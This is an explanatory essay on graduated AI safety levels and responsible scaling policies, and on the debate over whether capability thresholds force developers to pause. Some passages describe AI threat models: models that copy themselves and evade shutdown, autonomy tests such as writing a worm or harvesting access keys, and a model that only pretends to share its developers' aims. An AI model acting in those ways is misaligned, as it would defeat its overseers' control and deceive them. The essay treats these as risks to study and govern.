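# Whether graduated AI safety levels turn stopping points into upgrade points

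## What are AI safety levels, and when do they require a developer to stop?

AI safety levels are steps on a scale that matches the protections around an AI model to the harm the model could do. The more dangerous the abilities a model shows in testing, the higher its level and the stronger the protections required. A developer sets out its scale in a safety framework, a published policy that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework from a major developer in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within a year. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and came up with the idea of these policies. Most frameworks are voluntary,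 though a few governments have begun to write some of the practices into law (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

### The if-then form

Each level rests on a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, details one example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In this example, the capability threshold that triggers the promise is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky imagines a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent.

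Under the "then" half, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training. Until it can do both, the developer should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

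Much of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon get safeguards soon, while people who doubt that such models will ever arrive have to accept little beyond the testing. When METR first described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it hoped to win over both supporters of a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. But the approach depends entirely on the test, and Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment paper that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has the capability in question.

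### Anthropic's first scale

The policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted, its Responsible Scaling Policy, put this form into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy deals only with catastrophes, meaning events on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. In outline, the scale ran like this:

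| Level | What the model can do | Before training or storing it | Before using or releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | No requirements | No requirements |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Ordinary good practice: usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting misuse |
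| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that would probably defeat non-state thieves and cost a state dearly; a written definition of ASL-4 | Experts try hard to extract catastrophic help and fail; automated detection of misuse, inside the company as well as outside |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

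Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It left ASL-4 undefined because it thought any definition written in 2023 would become outdated, but committed to defining it before training an ASL-3 model. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, copy itself and gather resources in the real world while evading shutdown, or greatly boost a malicious AI programme. The safeguards for such a model might depend on research nobody had done. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic gave the example of using a model's internal mechanisms to show that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically.

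In 2023, Anthropic used "ASL-3" to mean either a set of safeguards or a model that needed them. From October 2024 the term meant only the safeguards, and in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used the levels only to describe protections on models that already exist.

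### How the tests decide a level

A model could reach ASL-3 through either its autonomy or its potential for misuse. To test autonomy, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that quietly collects customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that spreads across badly defended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic had published no comparable test for misuse. It was still working out with biosecurity experts which abilities mattered and how to measure them, so the biological weapons part of the threshold was at first defined only in words.

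The tests were designed to find dangerous abilities that a model's safety training might hide. A model counted as ASL-3 if extra training would bring out such an ability for less than 1% of the original training cost, because someone who stole the model could afford that too.

Timing also mattered, because a model gains ability as it trains and could cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It intended the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety margin. If real danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should give a warning at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic would test a model at just under 10 units, get no warning, and test it again at just under 40, still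 a third below the danger level.

That calculation requires knowing roughly where 60 is. A year later, Anthropic reported in its version history that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. Anthropic dropped the figure in the October 2024 version.

### What happens when a test trips

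Under the 2023 policy, if the next level's safeguards for training and storage already exist, Anthropic makes sure they are in use and continues training. If they do not, it pauses training and works out whether the test was too cautious. If so, it develops new tests, updates the policy and resumes training; otherwise, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already passed the next level's threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether the danger justifies deleting them. When a model already on the market turns out to be more capable than previously thought, Anthropic stops signing up new customers and checks whether existing uses amount to an emergency.

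The harshest outcome on this list is the deletion of one set of model weights, followed by a post-mortem and a revised procedure. None of the outcomes has Anthropic giving up on models of that capability. The company's stated goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe.

Both sides of the later argument can cite Anthropic's announcement. The company wrote that its levels implicitly oblige it to "temporarily pause training" of stronger models whenever its ability to scale up its AI outruns its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also presented the safety work as a way to "unlock further scaling". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during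 which customers would keep the models they already had.

The requirement to stop had one exception, known as an escape clause. METR had suggested that a developer might keep scaling if its rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's version was narrower, allowing the company to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

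### Training, internal use and release

A developer can stop in at least three ways. It can stop training a model, stop its own staff from using it, or withhold it from the public. In METR's original example, a model that could help build a biological weapon, the kind of stop depends on which safeguard is lacking. If the developer cannot prevent users from getting that help, METR said, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and avoid developing any more models with that ability until its security improves.

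Anthropic made much the same distinction. Its containment measures governed training and storage, while its deployment measures governed use by employees as well as customers. A company with excellent security but poor filters could therefore have kept training an ASL-3 model that nobody was yet allowed to use. Anthropic's chief executive was a little stricter at the British government's AI summit that November. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that once a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will neither deploy it nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

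Other companies divide their levels differently. OpenAI's High level chiefly restricts release, while its Critical level also requires safeguards during development. Across the twelve frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Halting deployment alone does not stop capabilities from advancing, since a company can hold back a product for two months, losing some revenue, while it trains a more capable successor.

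### Pause, stop or upgrade

Suppose a developer tests a half-trained model and finds that it could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon.

Under a **conditional pause**, the developer halts until the required safeguards are ready. For example, it might spend five months building filters and tightening security, then resume training after outside experts try and fail to break the filters. The pause lasts longer if the safeguards are harder to build, and it could last many years if nobody knows how to build them.

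Under a **terminal stop**, a developer whose model reaches a given capability must shelve the model and train no others with that capability, whatever safeguards the developer could add. The work can continue only if the rule changes.

The threshold is an **upgrade point** if, in practice, reaching it leads the developer to strengthen its safeguards and continue working. Here the developer expected the test result a year ahead and built its filters in advance. It turns them on the same week the test shows that the model has reached the threshold, without pausing training.

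The same written rule can create a conditional pause or an upgrade point. "No further training until the filters work" produces a five-month halt at a company that has no filters and an upgrade at one that does. The result also depends heavily on who decides that the filters work. Anyone can read a policy to see whether it contains a terminal stop, but until a model reaches the threshold, it is hard to know whether a conditional rule will force a pause.

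Some rules that look like permanent stops are conditional pauses, because good enough safeguards would end them. METR wrote in 2023 that a developer might commit to an "indefinite pause" if AI gained the potential to bring about human extinction. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below their thresholds. These are serious commitments, and for a dangerous enough model they might hold for decades.

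There are therefore two questions about whether safety levels make developers stop. The first is whether the written rules require developers to stop, and if so, whether permanently or only until safeguards are in place. The second is whether reaching a level has actually stopped any developer from training, using or releasing a model. The answers can differ, because a company might stop when no rule requires it to, or rewrite a strict rule shortly before it would have applied.

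It is also hard to tell why a company reached a level without pausing. The level may have led it to prepare the safeguards in advance. Anthropic (2026) describes its early policy as a "forcing function", a requirement meant to make the organisation finish safety work that it might otherwise have put off. If such a requirement succeeds, no pause is needed. But the company may instead have had a finished model and impatient customers, and settled for the safeguards it happened to have. These cases look much alike from outside, and telling them apart takes evidence about when the safeguards were ready and how well they held up.

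## Why do critics say the levels make stopping the exception, and what do defenders reply?

Most of the argument over safety levels happened in the autumn of 2023, in the weeks after Anthropic published its policy. No model had yet reached a level that required anything new, so both sides were guessing how a company would behave when one did. People called these frameworks responsible scaling policies, after Anthropic's, and the name was one of the first things the two sides argued about.

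Siméon Campos wrote the longest critique that October. He had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies for about ten months, and had been studying the safety rules of dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. The three best-known defenders all had ties to the companies or to the idea. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had helped draft its policy. Paul Christiano had founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and was promoting the policies to developers. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, is married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

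The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Christiano thought that in an ideal world, pausing immediately would be safest. Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if developers built very advanced systems soon and in the current way. Both defenders disagreed with the critics about what to ask of companies in a world that was not about to pause.

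### What the name assumes

Campos objected that the term "responsible scaling" implies the company will scale whatever the safety tests find, and that only how it scales is undecided. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to say at the top of each one that they had made the commitments in the middle of a race and could not show that the commitments were enough. Another critic compared the phrase to "responsible fishing policy" or "responsible diving policy", which nobody would read as a plan that might end with no fishing or diving.

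Critics can cite Anthropic's own descriptions of its plan, in which a bigger model is the reward for safety work. The clearest example is its line about solving safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". In the same announcement, Anthropic said it planned to use the strongest models from one level to develop safety features for the next, and hoped that rivals would adopt the same system and start a "race to the top" on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the interviewer Logan Bartlett that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

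A reader of Hubinger's defence objected that the incentive is flawed because a company can resume scaling once it meets the conditions in its policy, whether or not it has solved the underlying problem. The reader argued that a company that wrongly believes it has solved the problem gets the same reward as one that has, so only conscience or fear for its own survival would make it check again.

Hubinger replied that these policies "are pauses done right". He argued that anyone who calls for a pause presumably has some idea of what would end it, so they should write that condition down and campaign for companies and governments to adopt it. A call for a pause with no such condition gives a government nothing definite to enact. Hubinger sympathised with people who want a permanent stop but thought the demand unrealistic for now. He added that the best way to achieve even a full stop would probably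 be the same kind of policy, with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet.

One reply came from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Aguirre said the letter did not rest on any particular capability, but on its signatories' worry that companies were racing to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurance that they were safe. He wanted the pause to actually happen, and to continue until someone had positively shown that the danger was gone. Above all, he did not want anyone to presume that the pause would end "once" the right protections were in place, because such protections might turn out to be impossible. He also pointed out that a company deciding for itself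 when to resume faces the same competitive pressure that drives it to scale, and he wanted the company to prove its case to outside regulators instead.

"Stop until the safeguards work" and "continue once the safeguards work" are logically the same rule, but they can lead to different decisions when nobody can tell whether the safeguards work or nobody knows how to build them. A company that sees scaling as normal will be inclined to go ahead in a doubtful case, while one that sees itself as paused will be inclined to wait. Neither side offered evidence on whether wording has that much psychological effect on a company's decisions.

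Christiano thought it useful for companies to claim openly that they were acting responsibly, because others can then criticize them if they cannot back up the claim. But he accepted that the word "responsible" could create a false sense of security, and that people could reasonably object to applying it to a 1 percent risk of extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the debate in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an alternative name. He also argued that "scaling" was the wrong word. He thought Anthropic had something like a plan for releasing models, but that no company had published anything close to a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train.

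### Proving danger or proving safety

Campos's central complaint was about what a company has to show before it continues. In nuclear power, the operator and the regulator first agree on an acceptable level of risk. The operator then has to demonstrate that the plant stays below it, and fails if it doesn't know. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to limit core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for once in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about once in a million.

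Anthropic set no such figure. It named a dangerous ability, tested for it, and continued if the model fell short. Campos thought this left out the most important step, explaining why a model below the threshold is safe enough. One of METR's example thresholds was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing a biological weapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10 percent of those graduates, which nobody can answer without a stated limit on the risk. Similarly, Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world. That might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure.

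He tried to fill in the missing number by asking forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Some estimates were above 1 percent, and the highest was 5 percent. A few acquaintances' guesses are poor evidence, and experience so far adds little. Anthropic has run models under ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, but even if the risk were 5 percent a year, the chance of surviving until now would have been above 90 percent.

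Akash Wasil, who wanted the people working on these policies to spend more effort on government regulation, framed the same objection as one about the burden of proof. He feared that governments would copy the approach into law and tell companies they could keep scaling until auditors found clear signs of danger. Other high-risk industries work the other way round. METR, then called ARC Evals, did lean towards continuing in its founding description of the policies, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*. It wanted policies that reliably prevent dangerous situations but "don't prevent development when it's safe".

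Anthropic might have disputed the contrast. It likened its policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers must do to demonstrate safety before a product goes on sale. The comparison is fair for the release of an ASL-3 model, because skilled outsiders had to try to extract catastrophic help from the model and fail. It doesn't hold below the ASL-3 threshold, where a model that scores low on the dangerous-capability tests needs no further case for its safety. The policy then relies entirely on those tests to detect dangerous capabilities.

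Hubinger had written that companies could test for dangerous capabilities "reliably and robustly", given extra training of the model and careful engineering. A critic answered that people keep finding new ways to draw abilities out of existing models, such as chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Testers who didn't know about this technique would have underestimated every model they looked at. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly. He still thought the problem was manageable, because such techniques added little compared with training a bigger model, and because a company could test directly for the skills that make them work, such as a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. He said chain of thought did not help much on most tasks, but this view was soon outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of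 its models trained to reason at length before answering, and they were far better at mathematics and programming than its earlier ones.

Defenders mainly replied that there was still time. Christiano thought the current risk was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to greater danger. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. He added that if it did, the world had mostly lost already, because no government had anything in place to deal with it.

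One reader who was willing to defend the six-month pause shared the intuition about the next generation but would not risk lives on it. He did not trust anyone's judgement enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, among people who do not know they are being put at risk.

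Another defender agreed that putting the burden of proof on the company was safer and probably right, but said that researchers may need to build and study a more capable model to get evidence about whether such models are safe. A strict rule would forbid them to build it until they had that evidence. Others said that a good policy would make the company present a convincing safety argument before each risky step. Wasil could have accepted such a policy, but complained that nobody had published one.

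Christiano and Campos were not far apart on the facts, but they judged the policies by different standards. Christiano thought that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, and that a lot of risk would remain. He considered that a great success compared with what AI companies would otherwise do. Campos compared the policies with the risk society accepts from a nuclear plant, a standard they miss by several orders of magnitude. The choice of standard depends on how much risk a private company should be allowed to impose on everyone else when its competitors are imposing more, which better testing would not settle.

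### Who writes the next level

Anthropic's first policy defined safety levels only up to ASL-3. The biosafety levels that inspired it cover existing pathogens, but the upper AI levels describe systems that nobody has built, and Anthropic compared writing them to "building the airplane while flying it". The company would write the ASL-4 requirements and its staff would run most of the tests. Its board would approve the requirements after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Critics worry that a company that writes its own requirements will choose ones it can meet.

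Wasil argued that Anthropic could keep its promise to define ASL-4 just by publishing a post. The company could write that an ASL-4 model can copy itself in the wild or match people at most intellectual tasks, that it would align such a model with version 2.0 of its existing training method, and that its own security would be even better. In a firmer promise, he said, Anthropic would name an open problem it had to solve and explain how anyone could verify the solution.

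Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where much of this debate took place, gave the clearest early version of the argument that a stopping point is really an upgrade point. Anthropic had to implement a list of security measures before training an ASL-3 model. Habryka granted that the measures were expensive, but he argued that they had nothing to do with how the model behaved and that Anthropic could carry them out whenever it chose. By "pause" he meant that the company wanted to keep scaling but was unable to, and he could not picture that happening. He compared the measures to OpenAI's recent promise to devote a large share of its computing power to alignment research while it trained its next model, which he said nobody would describe as a commitment to pause.

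Hubinger answered that if Anthropic found itself training an ASL-3 model before finishing the security work, its written promise would require it to pause until the work was done. That could happen, since security work is slow and nobody knew when the capability would arrive. He agreed that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause, but thought it reasonable because a model that had only just reached ASL-3 and that nobody could use posed little danger. The stronger conditions would come with ASL-4.

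Habryka was not persuaded and called the description "barely" true. The two disagreed partly about what counts as a pause. For Hubinger, a company that has promised to halt if it is late has committed to a pause. Habryka reserved the term for cases where the company might be unable to meet the condition even by spending money and effort.

When Hubinger argued for leaving the highest safety levels undefined, he also described how things might go well. He presented this as one possible route to success, not as a forecast.

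1. Companies promise to stop scaling when models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet set targets for safety and security. At first the capability tests do nearly all the work, by showing that models are too weak to take over. Every policy says openly that no one yet knows what would show a more capable model to be safe.
2. Governments see the system working and turn it into binding regulation.
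3. Before models become capable of taking over, researchers learn how to measure whether a developer really understands its model. The measure has to be good enough to rule out a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.
4. Governments make that test compulsory for any model that might be capable of a takeover.
5. Companies that reach this point either understand their models well enough to pass, or find themselves blocked. A blocked company has to move people and computing power from scaling to research on how models work inside.

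Hubinger thought researchers could already measure what a model could do, but had no good way to establish what it would choose to do. He expected any test of understanding written in 2023 to be easy to game, so he did not want companies to invent a requirement anyway. He preferred to leave an "explicitly empty hole" that better science could fill.

Anthropic had said that any attempt to define all the future levels immediately would almost certainly not stand the test of time. A critic replied that it was easy to write lasting requirements, but hard to write ones that also allowed scaling to continue. Someone who set the bar by what safety demanded could start very high and lower it when the science improved. On this view, waiting to define the levels makes sense only if one has already decided that companies should scale as far as they safely can, an assumption Anthropic had not argued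 for.

The same critic suggested that a company could commit to passing a test that did not exist yet, and name the people who would decide whether the test was good enough, such as any two of three well-known sceptics of current alignment methods. This would take the judgement away from the company without requiring anyone to solve the science first. The critic wanted to see which conditions companies would accept. If they refused every condition they did not already expect to meet, that would show that the policies were a way to avoid pauses.

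Christiano, too, wanted outside checks. He considered board approval of changes much better than nothing, but he also hoped for independent oversight, outside security audits and more detail on ASL-4. Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 included security against determined governments, which he expected the company to find extremely difficult to achieve. The level was still unwritten, but it therefore had at least one condition that Anthropic might fail to meet.

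Later reviewers found that the gap remained. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a survey of criticisms, noted that outsiders could read the companies' loosely worded thresholds in different ways. It also quoted Anthropic as saying, more than a year after its first policy, that it was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4 safeguards.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave a score of 50 percent to one framework's rule for halting development at a Critical capability level. The developer had clearly promised to halt until it specified safeguards for that level, but it could resume without showing that they would work. The halt also began only after a model had passed the threshold, so a critically dangerous model could exist before any adequate protection did. This comes close to a textbook upgrade point, in which the developer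 meets the condition for continuing by writing a document.

Whoever judges the safeguards will also have views about who else might build the technology. In 2023, Campos criticized METR's escape clause for careful companies with reckless rivals, calling it the white knight clause. He said every company sees itself as one of the good ones, so every company could use it. In *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?*, Remmelt (2026) asks readers to write a policy for an AI company whose chief executive will approve anything that follows from a given set of premises. The premises include that bad people are scaling AI, that good people are too, that the bad ones will continue if the good ones pause, and that a company that falls behind can no longer make the most advanced AI safer. Someone who accepts all of these has a reason to continue at any level of danger, and the reason gets stronger as the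 danger grows. The dispute over who writes the requirements is therefore only partly about honesty, since sincere people who hold those premises would also write requirements that let them continue.

### Regulation and the campaign for a pause

Critics also feared that the policies would do harm outside the companies by persuading politicians that someone was already dealing with the problem. Campos expected companies to push governments towards the weak version by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would damage innovation. Lawmakers would have trouble telling it from a strong version, because the two differed in details that nobody had quantified. They would also like being told that safety and progress did not conflict.

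Wasil's criticism was about timing. The British government was about to hold an international summit on AI safety, and ministers wanted a substantial result. Wasil worried that if companies offered a mild plan with a reassuring name, ministers might accept it and move on, when a united push for something stronger could have succeeded. He thought that defenders' descriptions of ideal policies lent credibility to the much weaker ones that companies wrote. He also resented what he read as an effort by METR to cast supporters of a moratorium as extreme, though another reader found no such claim in METR's post.

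None of the three defenders thought voluntary policies were enough. Christiano wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, since it was unlikely that every company would adopt them or face adequate oversight. He also wrote that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He would have had "significant reservations" about the policies if he had believed they made regulation harder, but he believed they made it easier, because they give regulators existing practice to build on and make it respectable to say that serious precautions may be necessary. He thought the most likely alternative in the settings where he had promoted them was less action.

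Hubinger made a more political argument. He said governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies follow a standard and the rest don't, because the remedy is obvious. He also argued that early successes bring influence, citing research that American presidents tend to get more out of Congress after a legislative victory, even though one might expect the victory to have used up their influence. Finally, he said companies will more readily promise to give up future profits than present ones, so the best time to get them to agree to strict conditions is before those conditions apply.

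Karnofsky feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would win only a partial coalition. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might not stop chip production or improvements in training methods, so progress would leap ahead when the ban ended. A badly enforced law might drive the most cautious people out of the field and leave it to the least cautious. He still thought an American law against training models larger than the current best would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad because the next president could reverse it. He held both views with low confidence.

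By contrast, he thought a conditional pause could appeal even to people who found the risks far-fetched, expected researchers to solve the problems in time, or cared mainly about keeping the United States ahead. All of them could accept that a company should stop if its model proved dangerous and its protections inadequate. Once people agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about which ones.

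Campos replied that this was a compromise with only one side, because everyone on Karnofsky's list was less worried than Karnofsky, and the people who were more worried had objected strongly. Karnofsky accepted the description but thought that, in the circumstances, a deal with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. He also said METR had edited its post in response to Campos's request for a clearer distinction between company policy and what governments should do.

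Other critics thought he had misjudged the public. One cited polls in which many people favoured a strictly enforced global pause, and suggested that public disgust with the industry might do more than any regulation. Another reader doubted that people would still support a pause once they learned what it involved, because one that also covered chip-making, as Karnofsky's ideal version did, would more or less dismantle Nvidia, cause heavy job losses and make the stock market fall.

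Some later evidence partly supports the defenders on regulation, since the policies did not entirely prevent governments from acting. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) describes company frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A critic writing in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* also calls Anthropic's policy a likely catalyst for the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and for the promises companies made in Seoul.

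The California and New York laws require large developers to have a safety framework and follow it, but the company writes the framework. Another critic, writing in 2026, argued that the European Union's AI Act did not follow the if-then model either, because its duties apply to every developer of the most advanced models from the start, rather than once a model reaches a capability threshold. If that is right, the companies' levels influenced the Act less than GovAI suggests. It is nearly impossible to tell whether the policies drew support away from an immediate pause, because nobody can observe how the campaign for one would have fared without them.

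### What each side expected developers to do

Habryka's argument implied that developers would complete each list of safeguards roughly on time and carry on, and that they would change any requirement they could not meet. He later said he had repeatedly told people at the time that Anthropic could not secure its models against state-backed hackers and would rewrite that security standard before it had to meet it.

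Hubinger's story implied that the levels would sometimes stop a company. A company that reached the point of takeover risk without understanding its models would be stuck, and would have to shift its resources until it did understand them. His forecast also depended on regulation being in place by then, so that the company could not release itself from the restriction.

Christiano expected something in between. He thought Anthropic's policy would create urgency about protective measures and make a pause more likely if they were not ready, but wrote that the aim was to never end up in that position. Another defender said that a company that gets its safeguards in place soon enough need not pause at all, and that the policy should work this way. If a developer moved through every level without pausing, that would therefore fit both Christiano's hope and Habryka's suspicion. Their expectations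 of the developer's behaviour differ only when a safeguard is late or nobody knows how to build it.

After a defender said there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would force Anthropic to pause, Habryka set up a prediction market, where people could bet on whether a pause would happen. The early price implied a 35 percent chance of a pause lasting at least a month. Wasil said this had moved him somewhat towards thinking the commitment was real. Prices on such a small market are weak evidence, but they do show that informed people still took the possibility of a pause seriously.

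In early 2025, one reader who returned to Hubinger's essay thought its slogan was wrong for voluntary policies but might be roughly right for policies enforced by international regulation. He thought most companies were unlikely to have reasonable policies if powerful AI came soon, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet published its ASL-4 requirements. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step in his account. The critic who credited Anthropic with spreading these policies also called its presentation of them misleading, because the text did not strictly require a pause and he did not expect the company to pause.

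When Anthropic gave up most of its firm commitments in February 2026, several critics said events had proved them right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of another writer's remark that the company had "stopped pretending to have red lines". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, said he had never had any faith in the policy and asked readers to remember that he had been right to call it empty. In the discussion recorded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader willing to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand. Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies.

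## Under what conditions would a set of levels produce a stop?

A safety level makes a developer stop only if the safeguards it requires are late. How long the stop lasts depends on three dates, and a simple model with made-up dates illustrates what happens when each one moves.

Suppose a model crosses a capability threshold on date C, the developer declares the crossing on date D, and safeguards that meet the level's standard are ready on date S. The developer halts on D and resumes on S, so the stop lasts S − D, or zero if the safeguards are ready by D. A developer that declares late also leaves its model running without adequate protection from C until D, or until S if the safeguards are ready before the declaration and the developer turns them on at once.

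Suppose the safeguards take six months to build and the developer starts building them in month 7. Its model crosses the threshold in month 10, and the developer declares this immediately. The safeguards are ready in month 13, so the stop lasts three months. Every other row of the table changes one part of this example.

| | C | D | S | Length of stop | Time without adequate protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
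| Starting case | 10 | 10 | 13 | 3 months | None |
| Start the safeguards three months earlier | 10 | 10 | 10 | None | None |
| Declare two months late | 10 | 12 | 13 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Declare three months late | 10 | 13 | 13 | None | 3 months |
| Weaken the standard, so the developer meets it two months sooner | 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 month | None by the new standard, at least 2 months by the old one |
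| Stop only the public release | 10 | 10 | 13 | 3 months for release, none for training or staff use | 3 months inside the company |

### Moving the dates

Starting early gives full protection without a pause, as defenders hope, but the developer has to anticipate the threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* suggests testing for precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can have the dangerous one. A developer that found one in month 4 could begin work then and finish by month 10. Forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction. If the model crosses the threshold in month 7, the original schedule produces a six-month stop, even though the developer has done the same safety work.

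An honest developer can still declare late, because it may not know when C was. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 triggered early warning alerts or could not rule out that further testing would show that a new model had crossed a threshold. A cautious developer declares when it first has doubts, possibly before the model is dangerous. In the example, declaring in month 9 would lengthen the stop to four months. A developer that waits for proof might declare in month 12, and a vague threshold makes waiting easier to justify. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind once illustrated a threshold for AI research with a doubling of 2020–2024 rates, but that a later version mentions only "historical rates".

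Some unprotected months are also much more dangerous than others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at almost everything. It puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months, so a late declaration would do far more harm near the end than at the start. The scenario's numbers are a forecasting group's judgements, not measurements.

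Weakening the standard shortens the stop to one month, but the model then runs from month 11 to month 13 with less protection than the original standard required, and for longer if the developer never builds the rest. The formula doesn't count this as a shortfall because it measures protection against whatever standard is in force.

A partial stop may also let the risky activity continue. Amazon's framework, for instance, bars public deployment of a model that reaches a critical threshold until the company has appropriate mitigations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve developers on whether they would pause development itself until their controls were good enough. None scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

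### What an observer would need to know

A developer can avoid the three-month stop by starting its safeguards three months earlier, by waiting three months to declare that the next level has been reached, or by lowering the standard to one it can meet in month 10. If no stop occurs, the policy may have worked or it may have eroded. To tell which, an observer has to find out how good the safeguards are, who set the standard and when it last changed.

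Outsiders can check some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, by trying to break them. But they cannot lawfully try to steal a company's model weights, so they have to rely more on audits to check how well the weights are protected.

It matters who sets the standard because a developer's growing confidence is a poor reason to relax it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm that wants to develop a risky technology further than a regulator would, and that privately learns about the risks as it goes. In the regulator's worst case, the firm gets no bad news for a long time and becomes just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. A simple tax on development can fail very badly in this case. A hard limit on development protects the regulator, provided that the limit moves only when the regulator's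 own beliefs change. Under a voluntary framework, the company that wants to continue also sets the limit, so it may relax the limit after a year without bad news.

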